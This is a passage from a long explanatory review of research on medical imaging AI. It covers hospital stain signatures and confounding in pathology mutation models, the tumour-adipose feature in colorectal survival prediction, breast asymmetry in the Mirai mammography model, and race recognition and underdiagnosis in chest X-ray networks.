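Most of these models were trained on TCGA slides, and hospitals differ in how they produce slides, including how long they leave tissue in the dyes and which scanners they use. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained a network to identify the hospital that had supplied a TCGA slide. Its average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Standard methods of evening out the colours reduced the AUC only modestly, and it stayed above 0.85 for every cancer. In *Biased data, biased AI* (2023), features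 from a network trained to classify cancers were also enough to identify the right hospital, out of more than 140, over 86% of the time.

When Howard and colleagues tried to identify the hospital from clinical facts about the patients, the average AUC was only 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients seem unlikely to fully explain the result. They also artificially changed the stain on some slides from a single hospital. A network identified the altered slides perfectly, and its AUC was still 0.934 after the best colour correction.

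This becomes a problem when a mutation is more common at some hospitals than at others. A model can then predict the mutation by identifying which hospital a slide came from, and a test on slides from the same hospitals won't reveal this.

Howard and colleagues' answer is to keep each hospital's slides together. They divide the hospitals into three groups, train on two and test on the third, then repeat until every group has been the test. The difficulty is that a random division might put nearly all the mutated tumours in one group. They therefore have a program choose the division that makes the groups as similar as possible. In outline, it minimises

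Σₖ [(mₖ − M/3)² + (uₖ − U/3)²]

Here mₖ and uₖ are the numbers of mutated and unmutated tumours in group k, and M and U are the totals. For 32 of the 58 properties studied, the balance was as good as in an ordinary test.

Fifty-six of the 58 properties were predictable in the ordinary test. With hospitals kept apart, the AUC fell for 51 of these, and 20 were no longer detectable. These are some of the largest drops:

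| Property | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals separated |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation, colorectal cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK rearrangement, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| PIK3R1 mutation, squamous lung cancer | 0.614 | 0.386 |

Some of these AUCs are below 0.5, so the model ranked patients slightly worse than random guessing would at hospitals outside its training data. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that this may be due to chance because the mutations are so rare.

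The University of Chicago was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Models trained on some of its slides were more likely to predict African ancestry for its patients of European ancestry, presumably because they associated the hospital's stain with African ancestry.

Other predictions lost little or no accuracy, including those for STK11 and TP53 in lung adenocarcinoma, BRAF in colorectal cancer, and TP53 in breast cancer. Instability and the three breast receptors also remained detectable. So the STK11 signal that Coudray and colleagues found probably reflects more than which hospital a slide came from. EAGLE's results at outside hospitals are even better evidence for the EGFR signal.

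Splitting the data so that no hospital appears in both the training and test sets can hide a real biological link that occurs at only one hospital. Howard and colleagues recommend the split as an easy first check when no outside data are available.

### Following a different biomarker

A model can pass that check without detecting the mutation itself. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) analysed several cancers, datasets and types of model. It found that biomarkers depend strongly on one another and on clinical features of the tumour, so models learn a mixture of signals. Accuracy for one biomarker varied substantially with the status of the others.

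Colorectal cancer shows how this can happen, because BRAF mutations are much more common in unstable tumours. Take the same 1,000 tumours as before, 150 of them unstable, and suppose that 60 of the unstable tumours and 40 of the stable ones have a BRAF mutation. A model that recognises instability perfectly and knows nothing about BRAF would flag 60% of the mutated tumours and 10% of the others (90 out of 900). For a yes-or-no score, with ties counted as half,

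AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of positives flagged − share of negatives flagged)

This gives a respectable score of 0.75 for a mutation the model can't detect. Testing at other hospitals wouldn't reveal this, because BRAF mutations and instability occur together everywhere. So if models were inferring one from the other, we would expect both to pass Howard and colleagues' check, as they did.

The remedy is a stratified analysis, which calculates the AUC separately for unstable and stable tumours. In the example, the AUC would be 0.5 in both groups. Another check is how well the mutation can be predicted from simple clinical facts such as the tumour's grade, which is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look. If grade alone predicts TP53 mutations as well as a network does, there is little reason to think the network has found a sign of them. Pathology in Practice's *AI cancer tools risk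 shortcut learning* reports that Dawood and colleagues call for both kinds of test before hospitals use these models.

In The ASCO Post's *Research suggests AI pathology models may take unreliable shortcuts*, Fayyaz Minhas, one of the researchers, compares the models to someone who judges a restaurant by the queue outside. The queue is a reasonable guide unless something other than the restaurant's quality causes it. Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology* reports that accuracy often fell where the usual correlations were missing, but that the researchers still see a possible role for the models in deciding whom to test first.

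Stratifying by grade can make a model look worse than it is, because a mutation may itself make a tumour's cells look more abnormal. Grade is then how the mutation shows on the slide, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes a real effect. But a model that detects a mutation through grade has not found a new sign, whether or not the mutation causes the higher grade, because pathologists already have a word for grade.

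### Redrawing the tissue

Researchers have also generated counterfactual slides to see what a model responds to. One method, which the software package *Slideflow* supports, uses a generator that makes tissue images for a given class, such as mutated or unmutated. The generator represents each class by a list of numbers, and a list partway between two classes produces an image partway between them. A classifier can then score the images as they change from one class to the other.

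Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, alter real tiles instead. Their tool, MoPaDi, compresses and redraws tiles much as the autoencoder in the last section did with heartbeats, using 512 numbers, z, and a diffusion model. A classifier predicts the biomarker from the same numbers. MoPaDi works out the direction d in which a small change to z would most increase the score for the opposite class, and moves the tile that way:

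ẑ = z + α × 512 × d

It then redraws the tile from ẑ. Raising α in steps produces a series of images in which the tissue gradually changes.

The team tried this on instability in colorectal cancer, using the five tiles that contributed most to each slide's prediction. As MoPaDi shifted the tiles towards "unstable", glands disappeared, mucus and solid sheets of cells became more prominent, and a cell-counting program found more immune cells. Pathologists already knew all of these signs. Three other classifiers, built on different foundation models, also rated the altered tiles as more unstable, which makes it less likely that MoPaDi had exploited a quirk of one classifier. But these three had trained on the same TCGA slides as the original classifier, so they could share its confounders.

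Many of the altered tiles also changed colour in ways that suggested a particular hospital. To find out how much this mattered, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids of each pair of tiles. One had the original tissue with the new colours, and the other had the new tissue with the original colours. If f is the classifier's score, the part of the change due to colour is

½ [f(new colours only) − f(original)] + ½ [f(both new) − f(new tissue only)]

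This averages the effect of changing the colours before changing the tissue and the effect of changing them afterwards. Colour accounted for a median of 1.1 and tissue for 7.4, out of a total change of 8.9. So the hospital's stain influenced this model, but much less than the tissue did. The split is approximate because the colour-swapping method is imperfect and other differences between hospitals, such as sharpness, presumably count as tissue.

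The classifier's AUC was only 0.73 on TCGA and 0.67 on outside slides, compared with the pooled AUC of 0.94 for this task. The known signs may be enough to explain that performance, but a much better model could be using other features as well.

The study was also unlikely to find a new sign of instability, because the three pathologists who reviewed the altered tiles ticked features on a list prepared in advance and had no way to record others. Every other task the team chose, such as telling two liver cancers apart, also has well-known signs. The team didn't try to predict EGFR or STK11 mutations, whose signs are unknown.

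*His-MMDM* (2026) comes closer to addressing cases where the visible features are unknown. Its generator edits slide images to match a chosen genetic profile, so a researcher can in principle add a mutation and see what changes. But the changes could also reflect a related mutation or a hospital's stain, if the generator has learned to associate these with the chosen mutation. Researchers would still have to measure the change on real slides, and compare tumours from the same hospital that differ in that mutation but not in the ones that usually accompany it.

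None of these methods has yet produced a confirmed new sign of a mutation. The closest thing to a lead comes from using MoPaDi on lung cancer. Some squamous tiles kept clearly squamous features even after MoPaDi altered them to look like adenocarcinoma. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier may weight other features more heavily, but they don't identify them.

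## Cancer risk and survival models reduced to a visible feature

Researchers have traced much of the performance of two cancer models to something a person can see. One model predicts survival in colorectal cancer from the same kind of stained slides that the mutation models use. The other predicts future breast cancer from mammograms (breast X-rays).

### Predicting survival from slides

Stage II colorectal cancer has grown deep into or through the bowel wall but hasn't reached the lymph nodes. Chemotherapy after surgery helps only a small share of these patients and can have serious side effects, so doctors want to know who is at high risk. In stage III, the cancer has reached the nodes and chemotherapy is standard, but doctors still have to choose the drugs and the length of treatment.

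Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, developed a model on slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria. One network marks the tumour, and another gives the patient a risk score from patches of the marked area, each about half a millimetre across. Many patients were still alive when the records ended, so the training can't use everyone's length of survival. It compares patients instead, by looking for the scores f that maximise

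Πᵢ [exp(f(Xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(f(Xⱼ))]

The product covers each patient i who died of the cancer. The sum covers every patient j whom doctors were still following when i died, including i, and X stands for a patient's slides. Each fraction is the model's probability that patient i, of all the patients still at risk, would be the next to die.

The model's AUC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.698 on 1,239 other patients from the same period and 0.686 on 738 patients from later years. These AUCs are modest, but adding the model's score to nine standard clinical facts, including age, tumour grade and spread to the lymph nodes, raised the AUC by 0.055 in the earlier group and 0.038 in the later one. The nine facts explained only 18% of the variation in the model's scores, so the scores mostly depended on something else.

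### Sorting the tissue by appearance

To find out what, Wulczyn and colleagues grouped patches that look alike. They used a separate network, trained on everyday photographs to judge whether two pictures are similar. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, and similar patches get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then places 200 centres among these lists, assigns each patch to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches and repeats the last two steps.

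The team ran this on 100,000 patches and calculated what percentage of each patient's tumour patches fell into each of the 200 clusters. A linear regression on those percentages explained 73% of the variation in the survival model's scores in the earlier group and 80% in the later one. With 200 clusters and 738 patients, a regression would explain about 27% by chance, but the published figures include a correction for this.

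The clusters come from a similarity network that wasn't trained on tissue or survival, so they aren't the survival model's own internal features. This makes people more likely to be able to recognise them. But the clusters won't capture any difference that the survival model uses and the similarity network doesn't detect, which may account for some of the roughly 20% that remains unexplained.

Pathologists described only ten of the clusters, which together explained 57% and 61% of the variation, so these figures better estimate how much of the score people have put into words. Most of the descriptions use familiar terms, such as low-grade tumour that forms tubes, or small groups of high-grade cells in scar-like tissue. Part of the model's advantage may therefore come from measuring known signs more finely than a single grade for the whole tumour does. One of the ten clusters consisted of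 out-of-focus patches, which were associated with low risk. Blur is an imaging artefact, but these patches also showed mostly low-grade tumour, which could explain the low scores. In the later group, the regression showed no clear effect for this cluster.

### Tumour cells beside fat

The patches in one cluster showed small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that have lost much of their normal appearance) next to a lot of fat. The survival model gave these patches an average score of 2.76, while no other cluster averaged more than 0.97. Patches in which pathologists had marked cancer invading blood or lymph vessels, a known bad sign, averaged 1.03.

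Wulczyn and colleagues named this the tumour-adipose feature, adipose tissue being fat. They then used the percentage of such patches, with nothing else, to predict death from the cancer within five years:

| Patients | AUC, full model | AUC, fat feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stage II, earlier group | 0.680 | 0.645 |
| Stage II, later group | 0.663 | 0.634 |
| Stage III, earlier group | 0.655 | 0.629 |
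| Stage III, later group | 0.655 | 0.682 |
| Both stages, earlier group | 0.698 | 0.661 |
| Both stages, later group | 0.686 | 0.682 |

For both stages together, the feature recovers about 80% of the model's performance on the d scale in the earlier group and 98% in the later one. But the ten clusters that include the feature explain at most about 60% of the variation in the model's scores, so the feature alone can't explain more than that. The feature and the model therefore rank patients almost equally well overall but give some patients quite different risks.

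The computer measured the feature in these tests, so the team also checked whether people could recognise it. Two pathologists and three researchers without pathology training studied 50 examples, then practised on 50 more patches with feedback. They then judged 200 new patches, half of which belonged to the cluster. The pathologists classified 87.0% and 90.5% correctly, and the other three 90.0% to 95.5%. All five had co-written the paper, and some had probably seen many such patches before.

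### The test by pathologists

Scoring a whole tumour is harder than recognising a patch. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) tested whole-tumour scoring in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, using cases from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy, 119 with stage II cancer and 139 with stage III. Two pathologists trained on the published examples and some local cases, then examined every slide containing tumour under an ordinary microscope without knowing the patients' outcomes.

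They found the feature in 120 patients. It was in one place in 26, in several places in 31 and widespread in 63. Their independent scores matched for 72% of patients across these three categories and "absent". They agreed on whether the feature was widespread for 90% of patients, a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 on the same stain for vessel invasion, which pathologists already report.

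The main planned analysis counted the feature as present if it appeared in several places or was widespread. After adjustment for stage, patients with the feature died at 1.55 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). For deaths from the cancer itself, the ratio was 1.86, but the interval ran from 0.95 to 3.62, so this difference could be due to chance. The team had chosen the sample size assuming a ratio of 2.5.

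Patients with the widespread form of the feature died of the cancer at 2.29 times the rate of patients without it (1.09 to 4.70), while those with the feature in one place or several did no worse than patients without it. Of the 63 patients with the widespread form, 16 died of the cancer, compared with 20 of the other 195. These counts give an AUC of roughly 0.62 by the last section's formula for yes-or-no scores, ignoring differences in how long doctors followed each patient. This is lower than the 0.66 and 0.68 from automatic measurement in Graz, as expected from a coarser score, though the patients also differ.

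People using only their eyes have verified the feature on new patients in another country. The test was small, with 36 deaths from the cancer, and not wholly independent, because Google partly funded it and several of the original researchers took part.

### Why fat might matter

Fat lies outside the muscle of the bowel wall, so a tumour that touches it has grown deep, and doctors already use depth to stage the cancer. Depth does not seem to fully explain the feature's link to survival, however, because Wulczyn and colleagues found that the feature predicted survival even among tumours of one depth category, T3, which have grown through the muscle but no further than the tissue around the bowel. They suggested other explanations, including obesity, fat cells that help the tumour, and a ragged tumour edge that happens to reach into fat.

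Pathologists in Augsburg had meanwhile described a similar sign without help from the model. In this sign, which they call SARIFA, tumour cells touch fat cells at the tumour's edge with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared it with the model's feature in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. All 25 of the most typical patches in the model's cluster met the human definition, as did 67% of the 175 they reviewed. None of 125 patches from outside the cluster did.

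The researchers also examined 138 tumours without direct contact. About a third had tumour cells near fat, and these patients did not do significantly worse than the rest. This suggests that contact is what matters, but with only about 45 such patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

If contact matters, tumour cells may be taking fatty acids from the fat cells as fuel. Reitsam and colleagues report that high activity of FABP4 and CD36, two genes involved in moving fatty acids, is associated with a poor outcome. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because FABP4 is also very active in fat cells, so a tissue sample with more fat cells will show more FABP4 activity regardless of what the tumour cells are doing. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains the deaths.

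More recent work has strengthened the evidence that tumour contact with fat is linked to outcome, but has done less to explain the biology. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, studied a different survival model in more than 4,000 patients from four collections. In the two collections where they compared contact with the risk score, tumours that touched fat had higher scores, so the association isn't specific to Google's model. Poorly differentiated tumours and those that had reached the lymph nodes also tended to score higher. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, concludes that contact predicts a bad outcome, but every study it includes was retrospective.

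### Mirai and the difference between two breasts

In breast cancer, the feature already had a name. Mirai, a model that Yala and colleagues published in 2021, uses the four standard mammograms, two of each breast, to estimate the risk of cancer for each of the next five years. The review *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* reports that they trained it on 210,819 examinations of 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes an outside comparison in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the Tyrer-Cuzick model, which uses clinical risk factors.

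Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, found a clue to how Mirai predicts risk by accident. Some public datasets had images of only one breast, and Mirai needs both, so the team used a mirror image as the other. Mirai then rated every woman as low-risk. It did the same when they mirrored one breast from complete examinations, even if that breast had a lesion that needed attention.

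The test resembles the repainting of arteries in retinal photographs and has the same weakness, because identical breasts are unlike anything in the training data. It shows that Mirai gives a high score only when the breasts differ, but not that the difference determines how high the score is.

The team then built AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's first stage, a network that turns each picture into a grid of features, and replaces the rest with a comparison. *VMRA-MaR* (2025), a later model that borrows this step, gives it as a formula. After flipping the right breast to line up with the left, the difference at position (h, w) is

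D(h, w) = √( Σ_c [L_c(h, w) − R_c(h, w)]² )

L_c and R_c are the values of feature c in the left and right breast. In each of the two views, AsymMirai finds the small window where these values differ most, then averages the two differences to get the score. A doctor can see which windows produced the score.

Donnelly and colleagues compared the models on up to 16,314 women screened at Emory University in Atlanta:

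| Years ahead | AUC, AsymMirai | AUC, Mirai | Share recovered (d scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 75% |

The paper's paired tests show a clear difference between the two models in every year (p = 0.002 or less). The paper calls their performance similar and notes that the confidence intervals overlap, but the paired tests are more informative because both models scored the same women. The comparison may also favor AsymMirai, which was trained on other women from Emory, while Mirai was trained on data from Boston.

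### Matching the score and matching the reasons

Two models can have similar AUCs while using different signals, so a better test is whether their scores for individual women are correlated. The correlation between AsymMirai's and Mirai's scores was 0.68 for one-year risk and 0.70 for five-year risk, so AsymMirai's scores explain a little under half of the variation in Mirai's.

That is far more agreement than the shared outcome alone would produce. Only a few per cent of these women developed cancer, so two models with these AUCs and unrelated signals would have a correlation of about 0.01. But some of the agreement arises because AsymMirai uses Mirai's first stage.

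The correlation also allows a rough estimate of what AsymMirai leaves out. Suppose Mirai's score consists of a part that follows AsymMirai's score and a remainder unrelated to it. If r is the correlation, the effect sizes combine as

d(Mirai) = r × d(AsymMirai) + √(1 − r²) × d(remainder)

For five-year risk, Mirai's AUC is 0.71 and AsymMirai's is 0.66, which correspond to d values of 0.78 and 0.58. If the part of Mirai's score that AsymMirai doesn't reproduce were pure noise, Mirai's AUC would be only about 0.61. For Mirai to reach 0.71, that part needs a d of about 0.52, which is an AUC of 0.64. That part therefore predicts cancer almost as well as AsymMirai does, even though AsymMirai recovers 75% of Mirai's performance.

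This estimate assumes normally distributed scores, but risk scores are often skewed, which can make the correlation understate how well two rankings agree. The remainder may also contain asymmetry that AsymMirai measures badly. Donnelly and colleagues show three of AsymMirai's false alarms, caused by an implant missing from one view, a badly positioned breast and harmless calcium deposits. Mirai also gave the last two women high scores, in the 84th and 95th percentiles, but it put the woman with the implants in the 20th, so it may be better at ignoring misleading differences. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that Mirai doesn't rely on asymmetry alone, and that they can't explain its score when the two models disagree.

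Even where the two models agree, "asymmetry" is only a partial description. AsymMirai compares features inside Mirai's network that nobody has named. The window shows where the breasts differ most, but the difference could be in density, texture or something else. Radiologists already look for asymmetry, and other researchers built risk models from measured differences between the breasts as early as 2013. Donnelly and colleagues say their measure is related to the radiologists' concept but not equivalent to it.

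### Early tumours or future risk

The asymmetry could be a small tumour that is already there. Both models predict cancer much better one year ahead than two, and Donnelly and colleagues note that a cancer found within a year may already exist at the time of the mammogram. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026) says that Mirai's training data included cancers found at screening, so it could have learned what visible tumours look like. In the outside comparison with Tyrer-Cuzick, three programs designed to detect existing cancer had five-year AUCs of 0.63 to 0.65, close to Mirai's 0.67.

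A hospital can use Mirai's score to decide whose images need attention first, whether the model detects a tumour or a risk. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (2026) describes a study that calculated Mirai's one-year score straight after the mammogram and flagged roughly the top tenth of women, among whom the team expected about 60 cancers per 1,000. But the distinction matters a great deal for learning something new about how breast cancer begins. A useful test would compare Mirai and AsymMirai only on mammograms in which experts, looking back, still can't find the later cancer.

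Newer models mostly build on asymmetry instead of investigating it. *Mammo-FM* (2025) replaces the first stage of both models with a network trained on mammograms and radiologists' reports, and trains the new versions to copy Mirai's risk scores. The new versions may preserve the predictions, but they can base them on different features because their first stage is different. *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) adds an age predicted from the mammogram and also predicts which breast will develop cancer. It had higher AUCs than the released versions of Mirai and AsymMirai at all five time horizons in two datasets, so AsymMirai's measure of asymmetry leaves out information that other models can use.

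VMRA-MaR follows the asymmetry over time. If the most asymmetric spot barely moves between screenings, the model treats it as a lasting abnormality and raises its risk estimate. In Donnelly and colleagues' earlier figures, however, a stable window by itself is a sign of low risk. Only five of the 549 women with a stable window developed cancer, or 0.9%, compared with 2.6% in the full dataset, and most of the 549 had breasts that had hardly changed. The AUC of 0.92 reported for three-year risk in this group seems to support VMRA-MaR's approach, but it doesn't show that the group's risk was high.

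## Race and pain read from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that recognised Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. On X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, the AUC was 0.955 to 0.983. Other networks reached 0.96 on CT scans of the chest, 0.91 on X-rays of the neck and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists know of no sign of a patient's race in an X-ray, and most assume that an X-ray doesn't show it.

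Race here means patients' self-reported race, which Gichoya and colleagues treat as a social category, not a biological one. A network can therefore predict it only through things that correlate with it, such as body build, illness or the way hospitals treat people.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts can also judge sex and race from chest X-rays. They showed 480 X-rays to three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging. The radiologists judged sex fairly well but race barely better than chance. They had no practice beforehand, so people might still be able to learn the task, as Delavari and colleagues' observers partly learned theirs with retinal images.

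### Testing the obvious explanations

Gichoya and colleagues tested the likely explanations in two ways. They tried to predict race from the suspected cause alone, and they checked whether the networks still worked on images where that cause couldn't help.

| Suspected cause | AUC from the cause alone | AUC from images with the cause controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 among people of similar body mass |
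| Disease | 0.52–0.61 | 0.95 on X-rays with no finding |
| Bone density | – | 0.96 and 0.945 with the brightest pixels clipped |
| Average brightness of tissues | 0.50 | – |
| Breast density | 0.54 (0.61 with age) | – |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 | – |

Body mass clearly isn't the signal, although this test doesn't rule out differences in where people carry their fat. The bone test is less conclusive. Black patients have denser bones on average, and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray, so the team capped image brightness at 60%. They acknowledge that some bone may still have been visible.

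The disease tests also leave some doubt about how much disease contributes to the predictions. Diagnoses alone predict race poorly, and the network did just as well on X-rays without any finding. But the paper lists an AUC of 0.75 for a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, and the main text doesn't discuss this drop. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the drop could come from having less training data, but disease may also contribute more than the other tests suggest.

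Age, sex, disease and body build together recover less than a quarter of the networks' performance on the d scale. For mammograms, age and breast density recover about a third, so the paper's statement that proxies don't explain the predictions is too strong there.

Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps coarse patterns, such as the outline of the heart, and a high-pass filter keeps fine ones, such as edges and texture. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the images were severely blurred. Networks trained on high-pass images still did so when the team's radiologists could no longer recognize the images as X-rays. The team also removed single frequency bands, or kept only one, and concluded that the signal is present across the whole spectrum.

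Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and the networks still did better than chance at 4 by 4 pixels. Blurring reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, and adding noise reduced it to between 0.74 and 0.80. By these figures, noise removed more than half of the networks' ability on the d scale, although the paper describes that ability as resistant to noise.

The team couldn't locate the signal by cropping the X-rays either. When they divided each X-ray into a grid of nine patches, removing any one patch made little difference, and a single patch usually worked almost as well as the whole image. Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. Networks did better on images without the lungs than on the lungs alone, and best on the whole image.

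So the same information appears throughout the image, in both coarse and fine detail. This pattern could come from many small anatomical differences or from one property of the whole image, such as its exposure or contrast.

### How staff take the X-ray

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that the signal came from how hospitals take X-rays. In two of their datasets, all patients were X-rayed in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". The networks also did well on data from a single machine or a single hospital, although staff can use the same machine in different ways.

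Lotter found in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) that acquisition and processing settings differ between racial groups and influence AI predictions of race. One such setting is the view, the direction in which the beam passes through the body. The beam usually passes from back to front in patients who can stand, and often from front to back in those X-rayed in bed. Yayan points out in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) that the view is therefore closely tied to how ill the patient is.

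Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, call the view a major contributor to the recognition of race but don't estimate its share. If staff used the front-to-back view for 70% of Black patients and 50% of white patients, the view alone would predict race with an AUC of 0.60, by the formula for yes-or-no scores in the section on tissue slides. The two percentages would have to differ by 94 points for the AUC to reach 0.97. Exposure and image processing could add to the view's effect, but the view can't be the main explanation.

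Other evidence also suggests that race can be predicted from a property of the whole image. Burns and colleagues, cited by Sutariya and Petersen, predicted race from the greyscale histogram, which counts how many pixels have each shade of grey and contains no shapes. Average brightness was useless in Gichoya and colleagues' test, so the information is presumably in how the shades are distributed. That distribution depends on exposure and processing, but also on the proportions of fat, muscle and bone, so the differences could come from the imaging or from the body. Lang and colleagues' StylEx result, that bone visibility influenced a race classifier, is ambiguous in the same way.

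Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tried to get a description automatically. Their system takes small samples from two groups of X-rays, and a language model proposes differences between them. A second model scores each proposal c on the full groups A and B:

s(c) = average match of c with A − average match of c with B

For racial groups, the system's descriptions pointed to how staff had taken the images rather than to anatomy. This supports Lotter's finding only weakly. When Shen and colleagues tested the system on differences that radiologists had already confirmed, its first answer scored 47% overall and 23% on the hard cases. The system can also propose only features that its models can describe, so it could easily miss an unfamiliar one.

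Results from heart scans suggest that how networks predict race depends on the type of image. In ultrasound videos, networks predicted age and sex well but race less well, and the race predictions didn't transfer reliably to another institution. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* attributes the race predictions to known confounders. In magnetic resonance images, networks predicted race very accurately, even after researchers removed the heart from the images. According to *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, the saliency maps highlighted image artefacts and fat under the skin. Fat is part of the body, so acquisition settings may not fully explain the predictions even where they contribute.

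For chest X-rays, then, researchers have described part of the signal, but nobody has shown that the described part is sufficient.

### Whether diagnostic models use race

A network trained to diagnose disease could use this signal. Suppose doctors had missed more disease in Black patients, so that the training data wrongly labelled some of them healthy. The network could learn to lower its disease score whenever the signal indicated that a patient was Black. A radiologist checking its work wouldn't notice, because radiologists can't see the signal. The hospital signatures in tissue slides pose a similar risk, but researchers can at least separate those slides by hospital.

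The main worry is underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as falsely declaring a patient healthy. Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, and found more underdiagnosis among women, younger people and Black patients. The gaps between groups were larger than those of radiologists reading the same images. A simple classifier applied to CheXzero's internal numbers recognised Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, which the team suggests could explain the underdiagnosis.

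But a network can contain information about race without using it to diagnose disease. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested this on 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital. They took the list of numbers x with which a model summarises an X-ray, predicted those numbers from the patient's race, and subtracted the prediction:

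x̃ = x − x̂(race)

This in effect removes the average difference between the groups. They then trained a new disease classifier on x̃ and measured how far its AUC fell.

Across six models, the numbers predicted whether a patient was Black or white with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing race lowered the AUC for disease by only 0.0015. Removing heart failure, which the models encoded less clearly, lowered it by 0.018. The subtraction removes only linear traces, and a small network could still recover race from x̃ with an AUC of 0.91. But when Kim and colleagues used a method that also removes non-linear traces, race was still among the characteristics that mattered least. The result for CheXzero was similar, which counts against Yang and colleagues' explanation.

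Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) give a different account of the gaps in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals and found no statistically significant racial difference in AUC for any of them. The false alarm rate did differ significantly by race for 107 models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease, and for 54 models at the other, with a median gap of 6.

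These results are compatible because AUC measures only ranking. If a model's scores are 0.4 standard deviations higher in one group than in another, for the sick and the healthy alike, the AUC within each group is the same. But a cut-off with a 20% false-alarm rate in the lower-scoring group has a 33% rate in the other. The higher-scoring group also has fewer missed cases. Lotfinia and colleagues also found that the group with the fewest false alarms tended to have the most missed cases. The same pattern appeared in models whose image network had random, untrained weights, so the gap can arise even when the image network has learned nothing about race.

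Neither study rules out that diagnostic models use race. A model that adds a fixed amount to the scores of one racial group would produce the pattern that Lotfinia and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues' test could also miss such a shift. Suppose sick patients score on average 1.5 standard deviations higher than healthy ones, and a fifth of patients, equally common among the sick and the healthy, get an extra 0.4 standard deviations. The overall AUC then changes by only about 0.003, even though the difference in false alarms between groups can be large. A more sensitive test would be to remove the race signal and check whether the gap in false alarms shrinks.

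Such a shift can also have an innocent explanation, such as one group being sicker, older or more often X-rayed in bed. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which racial gaps tended to disappear after allowing for age, sex and disease. Gichoya and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they claim that models "appear to make use of" race to produce different outcomes.

### Removing the signal

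Sutariya and Petersen tried to suppress the signal before training. They trained disease classifiers on X-rays from Boston, then froze each network and trained a small race classifier on top of it. They tested both on X-rays from Stanford:

| Preparation of the X-rays | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average racial gap in disease AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
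| Everything outside the lung area blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Local contrast evened out | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

The AUCs for race are far below those reported by Gichoya and colleagues because these networks had learned to detect disease, and only the small classifier on top learned to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues discuss an earlier study with a similar set-up that reached an AUC of only 0.66.

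Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which reduced the recognition of race by about a quarter and barely worsened diagnosis. The evidence for this recommendation is thin. In Boston, cropping didn't reduce the recognition of race at all. The race classifiers were also trained only on Boston images, so the lower figure at Stanford may mean that they worked poorly on images from another hospital, rather than that cropping removed the information about race. Removing more of that information also didn't reliably narrow the racial gap in diagnosis. Blacking out the surroundings removed the most but left the gap unchanged, while evening out the contrast removed none but narrowed the gap slightly.

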